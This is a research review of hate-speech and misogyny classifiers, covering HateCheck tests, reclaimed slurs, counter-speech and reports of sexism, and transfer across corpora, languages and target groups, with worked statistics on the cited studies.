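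The researchers repeated the test after giving the models HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The excess false-negative rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and it barely changed for GLM. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the data don't rule out a modest benefit. DeepSeek still labeled the murder threat as not hateful, on the grounds that it did not target the woman for being a member of a protected group. That argument may have come from the definition's wording, which requires abuse of people "for being a part of that group".

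The definition significantly raised Hy4's excess false-negative rate for immigrants, from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because it mentions national origin but not immigration status. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and its outputs gave the absence of immigrants from the list as the reason.

### Reclaimed slurs and false positives

The study's false positive rates also differ between groups, but this may not reflect bias, because HateCheck's harmless sentences are not the same for every group. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) lists 178 harmless sentences about gay people, 136 about women, 125 about Black people and 106 about immigrants. Part of the difference in these counts comes from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or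 proud way. HateCheck includes them only for Black people, gay people and women.

Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs. GLM flagged 42% of the suite's 19 such sentences, compared with about 5% of the other harmless sentences about Black people. On the matched templates, which contain no reclaimed slurs, most differences between groups disappeared, but GLM still had an excess false-positive rate of 3.6 points for Black people (interval 0.2 to 7.8). The slurs can't explain that excess, but chance might, since the study made 28 such comparisons and had only 96 harmless templates.

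For the older BERT classifiers, which reclaimed words caused errors depended heavily on the training corpus. These are the shares of harmless uses that each one passed:

| Reclaimed word | Sentences | Davidson corpus | Founta corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word with a final "a" | 19 | 89.5% | 0% |
| "Queer" | 15 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Two slurs for gay men | 32 | 0% | 6.2% |
| "Bitch" | 15 | 100% | 93.3% |

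The classifiers made nearly opposite errors on the first two words. The Founta result matches Davidson and colleagues' test on real tweets containing the n-word, but the Davidson result does not. After training on the Davidson corpus, their logistic regression labelled more than half of those tweets as hate, while BERT passed nearly all of these sentences. The outcome therefore also depends on the model and on how the researchers merged the labels.

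Commercial services also flag reclaimed slurs too often, as Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found when they audited five of them in *Lost in Moderation*. The right label can also be less clear than HateCheck suggests. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that attitudes to reclaimed words vary within the communities concerned and that automated moderation fails to reflect this. Röttger and colleagues did check the sentences with acquaintances from the relevant groups, who agreed that all of them were realistic. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

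Matching sentences across groups has the same effect as leaving the category out. A model can therefore have an excess false-positive rate of zero for Black people and still flag many posts in which they use a reclaimed word among themselves.

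## Feminist speech and speech that objects to sexism

People also repeat hateful words to object to them. Feminist speeches and posts mention women, men, rape and abuse, and often quote the insults they condemn, so they share much of their vocabulary with the texts that a misogyny corpus labels as misogynistic. The classifier that Godoy and Tommasel trained on Urban Dictionary definitions scores the single word "woman" at 1.00. A classifier like this will have trouble distinguishing feminist texts from misogynistic ones.

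A classifier can learn to treat the word "feminist" as a sign of misogyny, depending on where its training data comes from. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia comments, the word was no more common in toxic comments than in comments overall. In *Blue-haired, misandriche, rabiata* (Muti, Gemelli and colleagues, 2025), annotators judged the use of "feminist" or "feminists" to be negative in 38.7% of 150 English Reddit comments and 82.7% of 150 comments from incel forums. Negative remarks about feminists are not always misogynistic, but a classifier trained on incel forums would probably associate the word with misogyny much more strongly than one trained on Reddit.

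A text can use feminist vocabulary and still be harmful. Lu and Jurgens (2022), in *The subtle language of exclusion*, point out that transphobic statements by trans-exclusionary radical feminists often seem positive and promote women's causes. A classifier that learned to treat anything that sounds feminist as harmless would miss these statements.

No published study appears to have run the same feminist speeches, posts or slogans through classifiers trained on different corpora. The closest evidence comes from the counter-speech in HateCheck, which consists of sentences that quote or answer abuse in order to object to it. These comparisons use the same sentences and model and change only the training corpus, but the sentences are short and invented. A study of real posts about feminism is more relevant but covers only one corpus. Tests of ready-made tools and prompted language models are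 the least able to separate the effect of the training corpus from other factors.

### Counter-speech in HateCheck

Several of the people whom Röttger and colleagues interviewed complained that moderation systems flag users for calling out abuse. The suite therefore includes 173 sentences that quote hate, such as "Statements like '[identity] are scum' are deeply hurtful", and 141 that refer to it, such as "You have to stop calling [identity] disgusting". All of them are harmless. Besides the two BERT classifiers, the team tested Perspective's "identity attack" score and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool:

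| Classifier | Accuracy, quoted hate | Accuracy, referenced hate | Hateful sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Davidson corpus | 26.6% | 29.1% | 75.5% |
| BERT, Founta corpus | 32.9% | 29.8% | 65.5% |
| Perspective | 15.6% | 18.4% | 89.5% |
| SiftNinja | 79.8% | 79.4% | 9.0% |

The choice of training corpus made little difference to how the two BERT classifiers handled counter-speech. Their results differed by 11 sentences on counter-speech that quotes hate and by one sentence on counter-speech that refers to it, although they differed by 38 percentage points on neutral statements about a group. Both classifiers flagged counter-speech about as often as hate. The Davidson classifier, for example, flagged 73.4% of the sentences that quote hate to oppose it and 75.5% of the hateful sentences.

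SiftNinja's high accuracy is misleading because it flagged very little overall. It flagged about 20% of the counter-speech, which objected to hate, but only 9% of the hate itself.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that more counter-speech in the training data would help the classifiers. The results of the classifier trained on posts written to trick earlier versions of it support this. Counter-speech makes up 27% of HateCheck's harmless sentences, and this classifier labeled 93% of the harmless sentences correctly. Even if all its errors were on counter-speech, it labeled at least about three-quarters of the counter-speech correctly. The low scores of the two BERT classifiers are therefore probably not caused by a limit of this type of model.

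These results combine all seven groups, so they don't show how the classifiers label speech that defends women. The Davidson classifier seems to have passed most sentences about women, so it may also have passed more counter-speech about women without distinguishing it from abuse.

Newer language models do much better. In the September 2026 tests, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate (15.6%), compared with 84.4% for Perspective in 2020. MiniMax's errors were spread evenly across the seven groups, so they did not depend on who was mentioned, unlike Hy4's and DeepSeek's failures to flag hate against women. MiniMax's explanations mentioned the quotation but gave as a reason for flagging the text that it "repeats a derogatory phrase".

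Another explanation for such errors, from Jin and colleagues, is that classifiers confuse hate with negative emotion. They had GPT-4 identify the emotions in GPT-HateCheck's sentences and found that the classifiers had the most trouble with sentences expressing annoyance, disapproval, sadness or fear. Counter-speech often expresses disapproval or sadness, but it also often repeats the hateful phrase, so emotion may not be the cause of the false positives.

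### One quoted insult, three corpora

Suppose a woman posts: My boss said "women are useless". An invented classifier uses only two features of a post, the insult and a reporting phrase such as "my boss said". It adds up their weights, like the classifier in the first section's example. Its training corpus contains 100 posts of each of these kinds, except that one version of the corpus has no reported insults:

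| Kind of post | Harmful labels, if reports count as harmless | Harmful labels, if reports count as harmful | Harmful labels, if there are no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct insult | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Reported insult | 10 | 90 | no posts |
| Reporting phrase, no insult | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Score of the woman's post** | **0.19** | **0.90** | **0.90** |

When the training data labels reports of insults as harmless, the classifier learns a weight of 2.93 for the insult and −2.93 for the reporting phrase. These weights cancel out, so the woman's post gets the same score as a post with neither. A direct insult still scores 0.81.

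Labelling reports as harmful gives the insult a weight of 4.39 and the reporting phrase a weight of 0, so the classifier scores an insult the same whether the writer is making it or reporting it. The corpus without reports produces the same weights, because it has no examples of a reporting phrase changing the meaning of an insult. A team that never thought about reports would therefore get the same classifier as a team that chose to label them harmful.

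Labelling reports harmless also causes errors. If someone writes that their boss said "women are useless" and adds that he was right, the post contains the same two features and also scores 0.19. A network that processes the whole sentence could learn the difference, but it would probably need examples of both kinds of post.

### Posts about feminism in a sexism corpus

The English part of EXIST 2021, an edition of the sexism competition, resembles the version with reports labelled harmful. Its "sexist" label covers texts that are sexist themselves and texts that describe a sexist situation or criticise sexist behaviour.

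Kalra and Zubiaga (2021), in *Sexism Identification in Tweets and Gabs using Deep Neural Networks*, trained several networks on 3,436 of these tweets and tested them on 2,208 tweets and Gab posts. Their best model, which combined BERT with a CNN, had an accuracy of 76.2%. They then checked its errors on texts that contained certain words:

| Test texts | Harmless texts | FPR | Sexist texts | FNR |
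|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,050 | 31% | about 1,160 | 15% |
| With "women", "woman", "girl", "lady" or "female" | 386 | 43% | 610 | 16% |
| With swear words or gendered slurs | 171 | 46% | 300 | 7% |
| With "feminist", "feminists" or "feminism" | 23 | 96% | 140 | 3% |

The model flagged 22 of the 23 harmless texts about feminism. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for this rate still runs from about 79% to 99%. Words for feminism were a much stronger trigger than words for women or even swear words.

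Accuracy does not reveal this problem. The model correctly classified 84% of the texts that mention feminism, a higher share than it did overall. But 86% of those texts had the label "sexist", so flagging all of them would have been slightly more accurate.

Part of the skew comes from attacks on feminism. About 80% of the texts with these words were in EXIST's category for ideology and inequality, which includes posts that discredit the feminist movement. Another part may come from EXIST's broad definition of sexism. Kalra and Zubiaga list several texts that they suspect annotators mislabelled, such as one deploring that hardly a day passes without a report of rape or other violence against women and children. Labelling that text sexist seems wrong in ordinary English, but it is correct under the competition's definition.

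The analysis shows that a classifier can treat a word for a political movement as nearly sufficient evidence of sexism. Because it covers only one corpus, it cannot show that a corpus with a narrower label would produce fewer false positives.

### Separating reports from sexism

Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020), in *He said "who's gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?"*, argue that a report of sexism is not itself sexist and needs its own label. They draw on speech act theory, the part of the philosophy of language that studies what people do by saying something. Someone who reports that a woman was told she knows nothing about football is not committed to the truth of that claim, as the original speaker was, and usually disapproves of the remark.

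They collected French tweets from October 2017 to May 2018, when many women were describing their experiences under #balancetonporc, the French counterpart of #MeToo. Their annotators sorted tweets with sexist content into three kinds:

| Kind | Example | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Telling a woman that her sex disqualifies her from discussing football | 45 |
| Descriptive | Claiming that women love housework | 780 |
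| Reported | Describing a boss who asked who would cook for her husband | 3,222 |

The other 7,787 tweets had no sexist content. (The counts are recalculated from percentages.) If a classifier detected sexist content in this corpus perfectly, four out of five tweets it flagged would be from people reporting sexism. That share is unusually high because about a third of the 205,000 tweets originally collected contained hashtags for such reports.

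Annotators could reliably distinguish reports of sexism from sexism itself. Five students labelled the same 1,000 tweets, and their agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average was 0.72 when they only had to recognise sexist content and 0.71 when they also had to choose the kind, so separating reports from sexism added hardly any disagreement.

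A classifier could still learn the distinction by relying on the hashtags. Chiril and colleagues found that these were about equally common in tweets with and without sexist content, so they don't help identify sexist content. But a classifier could use them to tell which of the sexist tweets are reports, and it could then mistake an insult with the same hashtag for a report.

Researchers could use this corpus to run the missing experiment. They could train two models of the same type, one with the reports labelled sexist and one with them labelled harmless, then test both on the same feminist posts. Any large difference in their errors would come from the labels.

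### Supportive and hostile replies

Detection tools also have trouble telling support from hostility in real conversations. *Misogynoir* (Kwarteng, Perfumi and colleagues, 2022) tested Perspective and HateSonar on tweets responding to four Black women who had spoken out about their treatment at technology companies. Misogynoir is misogyny against Black women, often combining stereotypes about race and sex. One test set had 150 hostile and 150 supportive tweets, and the other had 162 hostile and 2,976 supportive ones.

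Both tools performed poorly. They tended to flag tweets that contained swear words or explicitly mentioned racism or sexism, and to miss subtler hostility, such as telling a woman that her tone was the problem. They could therefore flag a supporter for naming racism but miss someone who politely denied it.

Even a low false-positive rate would matter in the larger test set. A tool that caught half of the hostile tweets and wrongly flagged 5% of the supportive ones would flag 81 hostile tweets and about 149 supportive ones, so nearly two-thirds of the tweets it flagged would be supportive.

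Some of the hostile labels are open to dispute, though. In one tweet labelled hostile, the writer doubts that Pinterest would send a private investigator after a former employee. Kwarteng and colleagues class this as judging a Black woman's experience from a white point of view, but the writer could also have been doubting a surprising claim.

Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, made objections to sexism a separate class. They collected tweets about British women MPs from 2022, including reactions to a newspaper story claiming that Angela Rayner had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson. They prompted five small open language models to label each tweet as sexist, anti-sexist or neither. Mistral 7B had the best macro-F1, 53.6, and an accuracy of 82.0%, so it presumably did well mainly on the tweets that were neither.

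Dutta and Banducci conclude that the models label too many tweets sexist and miss tweets that object to sexism. The way the tweets were labelled makes the second conclusion less certain. Three annotators labelled 510 of the tweets, and when they disagreed, the tweet got the label with the fewest votes. If two annotators chose "neither" and one chose "anti-sexist", a model that answered "neither" was counted as wrong. This may explain some of the missed anti-sexist tweets, but not the excess of "sexist" answers, because the same rule also increased the number of tweets labelled sexist.

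### Disputed labels

Chiril and colleagues have a strong argument against moderating reports of sexism, since deleting them silences the people moderation should protect. But there are also reasons to give reports a positive label. Researchers need to find them to measure how often women experience sexism. A quoted slur can still hurt readers, and some people quote abuse in order to spread it. However, a classifier trained with labels suited to measurement does harm when a platform uses it to delete posts. Keeping reports as a separate class avoids this problem, because later users can merge them with either side but cannot easily separate them once they are merged.

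Hostile generalisations about men, such as "men are trash", are harder to classify. Chiril and colleagues define sexism as directed against women, as do Kalra and Zubiaga, so their definitions exclude these remarks. HateCheck's definition includes sex as a protected characteristic, which covers men, but the suite has no sentences that test this. The codebook of Samory and colleagues counts rules about how men should behave as sexist, while EXIST
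counts it as sexist to present men as victims of gender-based oppression.

The case for counting remarks such as "men are trash" as abuse is that they condemn people for their sex. A platform that keeps them but deletes "women are trash" will find the difference hard to justify to its users. They also fit common definitions of toxicity, which depend on how rude a comment is, not on whom it targets.

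Objectors reply that the two sentences do different harm, because hostility to women is tied to violence and exclusion that men rarely face for being men. Women may also write such things in anger after being abused, and strict enforcement could remove their accounts of the abuse along with the generalisation. "Man-hater" is also a stock accusation against feminists. Muti and colleagues found it in 16.8% of the negative comments about feminists from a general Swedish forum. Annotators who believe the stereotype might see hatred in a factual statement, such as that men commit most sexual assaults.

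Labelling "men are trash" as abusive seems more justified in a general toxicity corpus than in a misogyny corpus, where the sentence has to be labelled non-misogynistic because it does not target women. A classifier that adds up word weights can then separate it from "women are trash" only by giving "women" a higher weight than "men", which also raises the score of "women deserve equal pay".

A corpus can avoid this by labeling separately whether a text is abusive and whom it targets. Both sentences then count as abusive, so the classifier can learn to detect abuse from "trash" instead of from the gender words. A platform could still treat the two sentences differently.

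## Models trained on general abuse and on misogyny, tested on the same Polish comments

A platform with a classifier for general abuse may hope that it also detects misogyny. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska checks this by training the same models on two corpora, one of general abuse and one of misogyny, and testing both versions on the same comments.

The general corpus, BAN-PL, comes from the Polish website Wykop.pl. Its harmful comments were removed from the site by professional moderators. The training set has 800 comments. The misogyny corpus has 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska. Of these, 446 are neutral, 377 are misogynistic and 44 stereotype women without open hostility. The main test merges the last two groups into one harmful class.

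GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 each labelled all the comments, and an expert decided only when they disagreed, so mistakes that both models made in the same way remain in the corpus. The expert also labelled 100 comments without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with GPT on 79% of them and with Grok on 73%. Some labels are also debatable. The paper's example of a gender stereotype, that you can take the peasant woman out of the barn but not the barn out of the peasant woman, seems to mock country people more than women.

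### Similar scores, opposite errors

The two base models are HerBERT and another Polish version of BERT. Gajewska also tested HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, two ready-made safety classifiers that other teams had trained to recognise several kinds of harmful text, including hate.

| Model and training data | Macro-F1 | Harmful comments caught (of 84) | Neutral comments flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
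| BERT, general abuse | 0.568 | 36 (43%) | 25 (28%) |
| BERT, misogyny | 0.753 | 65 (77%) | 24 (27%) |
| HerBERT, general abuse | 0.507 | 61 (73%) | 60 (67%) |
| HerBERT, misogyny | 0.760 | 55 (65%) | 12 (13%) |
| HerBERT-Guard, safety data | 0.686 | 42 (50%) | 10 (11%) |
| Bielik-Guard, safety data | 0.632 | 35 (42%) | 11 (12%) |

The counts are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. For example, BERT's accuracy of 0.580 after general training means 101 correct answers and 73 errors on the 174 test comments. The F1 score of a class is 2c/(2c + errors), where c is the number of comments in that class that the model got right. BERT's F1 scores of 0.497 for harmful and 0.640 for neutral comments give 36 and 65 correct answers. The class totals of 84 and 90 assume that the test set has the same mix as the whole corpus, so they could be off by a few comments.

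Both models did much worse when trained on general abuse than when trained on misogyny, but they made different errors. After training on general abuse, BERT missed more than half of the harmful comments, while HerBERT flagged two-thirds of the neutral comments, nearly as large a share as of the harmful ones. HerBERT's F1 was 0.595 for harmful comments and only 0.420 for neutral ones. After training on misogyny instead, BERT caught 29 more harmful comments with practically the same number of false positives, while HerBERT caught six fewer harmful comments but wrongly flagged 48 fewer neutral ones.

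The effect of training on the general corpus depended on the model, and was not simply to make it overlook misogyny. The effect may also have depended on the threshold, since a different threshold might have given HerBERT fewer false positives and more misses. The paper reports no AUC, which would have shown how well each model ranked the comments.

Gajewska concludes that broad safety training transfers better to misogyny than training on general abuse. But the advantage is mostly that the safety classifiers produce fewer false positives. Bielik-Guard caught one fewer harmful comment than BERT trained on general abuse. The safety classifiers also probably learned from far more than 800 examples, so the amount of training data, rather than its breadth, may explain the advantage.

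### How much 174 comments can show

A rate p measured on n comments has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 58.0% on 174 comments, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 65%.

Training on misogyny instead of general abuse raised accuracy by 17 points for BERT (interval 7 to 27) and by 24 points for HerBERT (interval 14 to 34). These gains are too large to be chance, but their size is uncertain. HerBERT-Guard was 6 points less accurate than the HerBERT model trained on misogyny (interval 16 points below to 3 above), so the two may be equally accurate. The two models trained on general abuse also differed by 6 points in accuracy, which could be chance, but their false-positive rates differed by 39 points (interval 25 to 52), which is too much to be chance.

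The intervals account only for variation in the choice of test comments. Each model has a single published result, and retraining on so few comments could change it noticeably. A further test with three separate classes has even less data, because only about nine of the test comments are stereotypes. HerBERT-Guard, after further training on the misogyny corpus, had an F1 of 0.667 on stereotypes and HerBERT had 0.316, but a handful of comments could explain the difference.

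The split of the data is also unclear. The paper lists 693 training, 174 validation and 174 test comments, which add up to 1,041, but the dataset has only 867. If the 693 include the validation comments, there is no problem. If the same 174 comments were used for both validation and testing, the models trained on misogyny had an unfair advantage, because their settings were chosen on the test data.

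Even with a clean split, the misogyny corpus had another advantage because its training and test comments are about the same woman and controversy. A model could learn which remarks about Lewandowska tend to be hostile without learning much about misogyny in general. The two corpora also define harm differently. A crude insult about her money might break Wykop's rules, but it counts as neutral in the misogyny corpus if it has nothing to do with her sex. Some of HerBERT's 60 false positives may therefore be correct under the definition it learned.

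### Topic and definition

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) treat differences in topics and class balance between the corpora, and differences in what the labels mean, as two separate causes of poor transfer.

They trained BERT on about 160,000 comments from the Wikipedia project that Dixon and colleagues had used, labelled as toxic or normal. They then tested it on tweets from the Founta corpus and from Waseem and Hovy's. To study the effect of topic, they used a statistical model to sort the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. Eleven of these were specific to Wikipedia, such as deleting articles or citing sources, and made up 54% of the corpus. The researchers trained a second classifier without the normal comments on those topics. These are the shares of tweets that each version classified correctly:

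| Test tweets | All Wikipedia comments | Without normal comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26% | 30% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35% | 40% |
| Normal (Founta) | 96% | 97% |

Removing the comments also changed the class balance, but that alone cannot explain the improvement. When the team varied only the balance, the amount of abuse caught and the number of false positives rose or fell together. Removing the comments, however, improved the classifier's results on all five kinds of tweet. Tripling the amount of training data at a fixed balance made no difference.

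Topic therefore matters, but correcting for it raised the share of sexist tweets caught by only 4 points. Most of the remaining failure probably comes from a lack of sexist examples and from the Wikipedia labels' focus on toxicity, since a sexist remark may not be rude enough to count as toxic. The classifier did catch every sexist tweet in the topic made up of swear words. Waseem and Hovy's doubtful labels probably contribute to the failure too.

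The classifier's overall macro-F1 on the tweets was 0.90, even though it missed three-quarters of the sexist ones. The test set had nearly eight times as many abusive tweets as sexist tweets, so the abusive tweets, which were easier to classify, dominated the score.

An earlier study had found the same weakness. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained BERT on four tweet corpora and tested each version on all four. One was OLID, a corpus of 14,100 tweets labelled as offensive or not, many of them about politics. Another was Waseem and Hovy's, which by then was practically a sexism corpus, because only 17 of its racist tweets were still available. These are the macro-F1 scores:

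| Training corpus | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

The classifiers trained on OLID and Founta each did nearly as well on the other corpus's tweets as the classifier trained on that corpus. Transfer to or from the sexism corpus was poor. In a separate test, a classifier trained on OLID labeled 97% of the Founta corpus's abusive tweets offensive, but only 43% of the sexist tweets.

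Swamy and colleagues conclude that corpora with a larger share of abusive texts generalise better, mainly because the Davidson corpus, which is 77% abusive, did well. The evidence is weak because the other three corpora all have similar shares, from 26% to 33%, and differ from the Davidson corpus in many other ways.

### An attempt to measure the dataset's share of the loss

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to calculate how much of the loss comes from the dataset and how much from the language. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, which is in English, and tested it on MLMA, a hate-speech corpus in English, French and Arabic. If S is the macro-F1 on a test set, then

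dataset effect = S(OLID) − S(MLMA English)

language effect for L = [S(OLID) − S(MLMA in L)] − dataset effect

The macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, a dataset effect of 0.364. The language effect, measured as the drop from the English MLMA score, was 0.065 for French (macro-F1 0.366) and 0.177 for Arabic (0.254). Ren and colleagues conclude that the dataset matters much more than the language, and attribute the loss mainly to different annotation standards.

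However, the dataset effect also includes class balance. Only 11.8% of the English MLMA tweets are harmless, compared with 72% (620 of 860) of the tweets in OLID's test set. Such a difference can sharply lower macro-F1 even if a classifier's error rate within each class stays the same. On OLID, this classifier found 67.9% of the offensive tweets and, judging by its score, wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. If those two rates stayed the same on MLMA, then among 1,000 English tweets it would miss 283 of the 882 offensive ones and correctly pass 106 of the 118 harmless ones. Most of the tweets it labeled harmless would be offensive, so F1 for the harmless class would be only 0.42. The macro-F1 would be 0.61, so class balance alone would account for about half of the dataset effect.

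The same calculation changes the language effects, because the balance differs between languages:

| | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tweets in the test set | 11.8% | 20.4% | 27.3% |
| Macro-F1 expected with the error rates from OLID | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Actual macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Remaining loss | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

After this correction, the dataset effect is about 0.18, and the language effect is about 0.14 for French and 0.29 for Arabic. For Arabic, language now seems to matter more than the dataset. These estimates are rough because macro-F1 cannot be split neatly into dataset and language effects, but they cast doubt on the original ranking.

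Another problem is that Ren and colleagues counted an MLMA tweet as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a tweet labelled "fearful" became offensive. The formula also assumes that, apart from language, the French and Arabic tweets differ from OLID in the same way as the English ones.

Class balance does not explain every loss of this kind. AUC does not depend on class balance, yet in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, BERT's AUC averaged only 0.672 when it was trained on one corpus and tested on another. The corpora were Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain, which contains posts from Twitter and Gab. Further training on posts from the new corpus, labelled by Llama 3, raised the average to 0.861. With up to 2,000 human labels as well, the best method for each pair of corpora averaged 0.914.

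Adapting a classifier to a new corpus can also worsen its performance on the old one. After Ren and colleagues trained their classifier further on 500 English MLMA tweets, its score rose from 0.431 to 0.510 on MLMA but fell on OLID from 0.795 to an average of 0.435 over three runs, which ranged from 0.248 to 0.686. Training on both corpora together lowered the OLID score by only 3 to 4 points.

### Hate speech in fourteen languages

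In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) controlled class balance better. They trained Llama 3 8B separately on hate-speech corpora in 14 languages and tested each version on all 14, with five runs each. Most training sets had about 4,500 hateful and 4,500 harmless texts, and most test sets were also close to balanced.

Some models transferred well to another language. A model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, the same as a model trained on Hindi. One trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, against 80 for the Persian model, which was trained on only about 1,000 hateful examples. At the other extreme, a model trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic.

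The team then used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, to compare these scores with three properties of each language pair. The correlation was 0.46 for linguistic similarity, 0.35 for overlap in collection periods and −0.19 for difference in corpus size. But each language has only one corpus, so the team could not separate the effect of the language from that of the dataset. English, French, Spanish and German transferred well to one another, but all four corpora came from the same 2024 compilation.

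In the published scores, training on a group of languages that had transferred well to one another beat training on a single language by about 3 points on average. The researchers had chosen the groups using the test results, which favours this method. Training on all 14 languages at once lowered the score on Persian from 80 to 64, so adding more data did not help by itself.

Open insults transferred most easily between languages. A model trained on Spanish recognised a Chinese post that called someone a brainless feminist bitch, but missed one that used a historical allusion to disparage women. The model trained on Korean did better on such posts. Bokaei and colleagues hypothesise, from reading examples, that shared culture may help.

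For sexism, *EXIST* allows a comparison between more similar datasets, because its English and Spanish tweets share the same label definitions. *Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025) reports that training on both languages together raised average F1 by 1.7 to 2.4 points over training on each separately.

### From one target group to another

A corpus can also be in the right language and about hate speech, yet cover the wrong targets. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, trained several models on general hate-speech corpora, on corpora about gender and on corpora about race. These are some of the macro-F1 scores for RoBERTa, with the score for labelling every text harmless added for comparison:

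| Training data | EVALITA, misogyny | Waseem and Hovy, sexism | Waseem and Hovy, racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test set's own corpus | 69.6 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| Founta, general hate | 58.5 | 51.1 | 75.5 |
| Four gender corpora | 86.3 | 85.7 | 46.3 |
| Two race corpora | 35.9 | 44.0 | 85.9 |
| None (every text labelled harmless) | 35.1 | 43.8 | 46.0 |

The model trained on race did barely better on sexism and misogyny than one that never flags anything, and the model trained on gender did no better on racism. The Founta corpus was more useful for both, but much more for racism than for sexism.

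The rise from 69.6 to 86.3 on EVALITA may overstate the benefit of combining the four gender corpora. Most of the tweets about women in one of them, HatEval, came from EVALITA and a related corpus, so some of the test tweets may have been in the training data.

Training on general abuse looks better on a different test. Bourgeade and colleagues tested another model, T5, on 58 posts that expressed hate about gender only implicitly. It detected 41% after training on the general Founta corpus and 33% after training on the four gender corpora, but 47% when Waseem and Hovy's tweets were left out of the gender corpora. With so few posts, these differences could be chance, and the test couldn't measure false positives because it had no harmless posts.

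All these corpora differ in more than their targets. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, removed much of the other variation by building a new corpus for each target group. Hateful texts made up 30% of each corpus and came in equal parts from the same four datasets. A small version of BERT often had an F1 above 70 on the hateful class when trained and tested on hate against the same group, and below 40 when the groups differed. Models trained on hate based on race or religion did especially poorly on hate based on gender and sexuality.

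This drop is the best evidence that the target itself matters, since neither class balance nor the choice of datasets can explain it. The amount of data may still contribute, because the training set about women had 27,960 texts and the one about men had 1,832. Differences in power between the groups seemed to matter less, since the results clustered by whether groups were defined by gender or sexuality, by race or by religion, and those for men, white people and Christians did not form a cluster of their own.

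However, training only on the group of interest does not always work best. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write posts about 34 groups in the voices of many invented people. When detectors handled a group poorly, training on posts about all the groups worked better than training on posts about that group alone.

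## What a comparison across datasets has to control

Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026), in *MISO-BR*, trained a simple classifier on their new corpus of misogyny in Brazilian Portuguese and reached a macro-F1 of 0.67. Other researchers had reported an F1 of 0.57 for the same type of classifier on MINA-BR, an earlier Brazilian corpus of hate speech against women. Passos and colleagues do not claim that their corpus produces better classifiers, because the two corpora differ in class balance, sampling, platforms, annotators, guidelines, label definitions and test sets. They write that a gap in F1 "measures the joint effect of all of these and isolates none".

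To attribute errors to the corpus, researchers have to use the same model and training settings throughout. They also need five other things:

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Several corpora | A quirk of one corpus looks like the effect of how its builders collected it |
| Several training runs per corpus | Luck in training looks like an effect of the corpus |
| One probe | One classifier gets harder sentences than the other |
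| One label definition | A classifier counts as wrong for following the definition it learned |
| A stated threshold rule | A classifier that flags more of everything looks biased |

Comparing classifiers trained on two different corpora can show that training data affects their errors, but rarely which property of the data is responsible. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* found that earlier studies reached different conclusions about which properties of a corpus help classifiers work well on other corpora.

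### The spread between training runs

Training depends partly on a random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training texts and some of the starting weights. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how much the seed matters in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They trained a large RoBERTa model 40 times on 4,601 texts from ToxiGen, a corpus of machine-written statements about groups, and changed only the seed. They also trained a smaller RoBERTa model 20 times on 100,000 comments from Jigsaw's competitions. They kept the runs that performed about as well as a published model, then tested them on texts from four corpora.

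| Training corpus | Runs kept | Texts on which at least two runs disagree | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 35 | 34.2% | 8.4% |
| Jigsaw | 18 | 23.9% | 6.9% |

The ToxiGen runs had similar accuracy on the ToxiGen test set, from 83.4% to 86.8%, but the seed changed the decision for a third of the texts. Gomez and colleagues compare this to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases. The comparison is somewhat too strong, because the two percentages together imply that about 30 of the 35 runs agree on a typical disputed text. The share of disputed texts can only rise as researchers add runs, so it does not show that ToxiGen produces less stable classifiers than Jigsaw. The two sets of runs also differ in model size and amount of training data.

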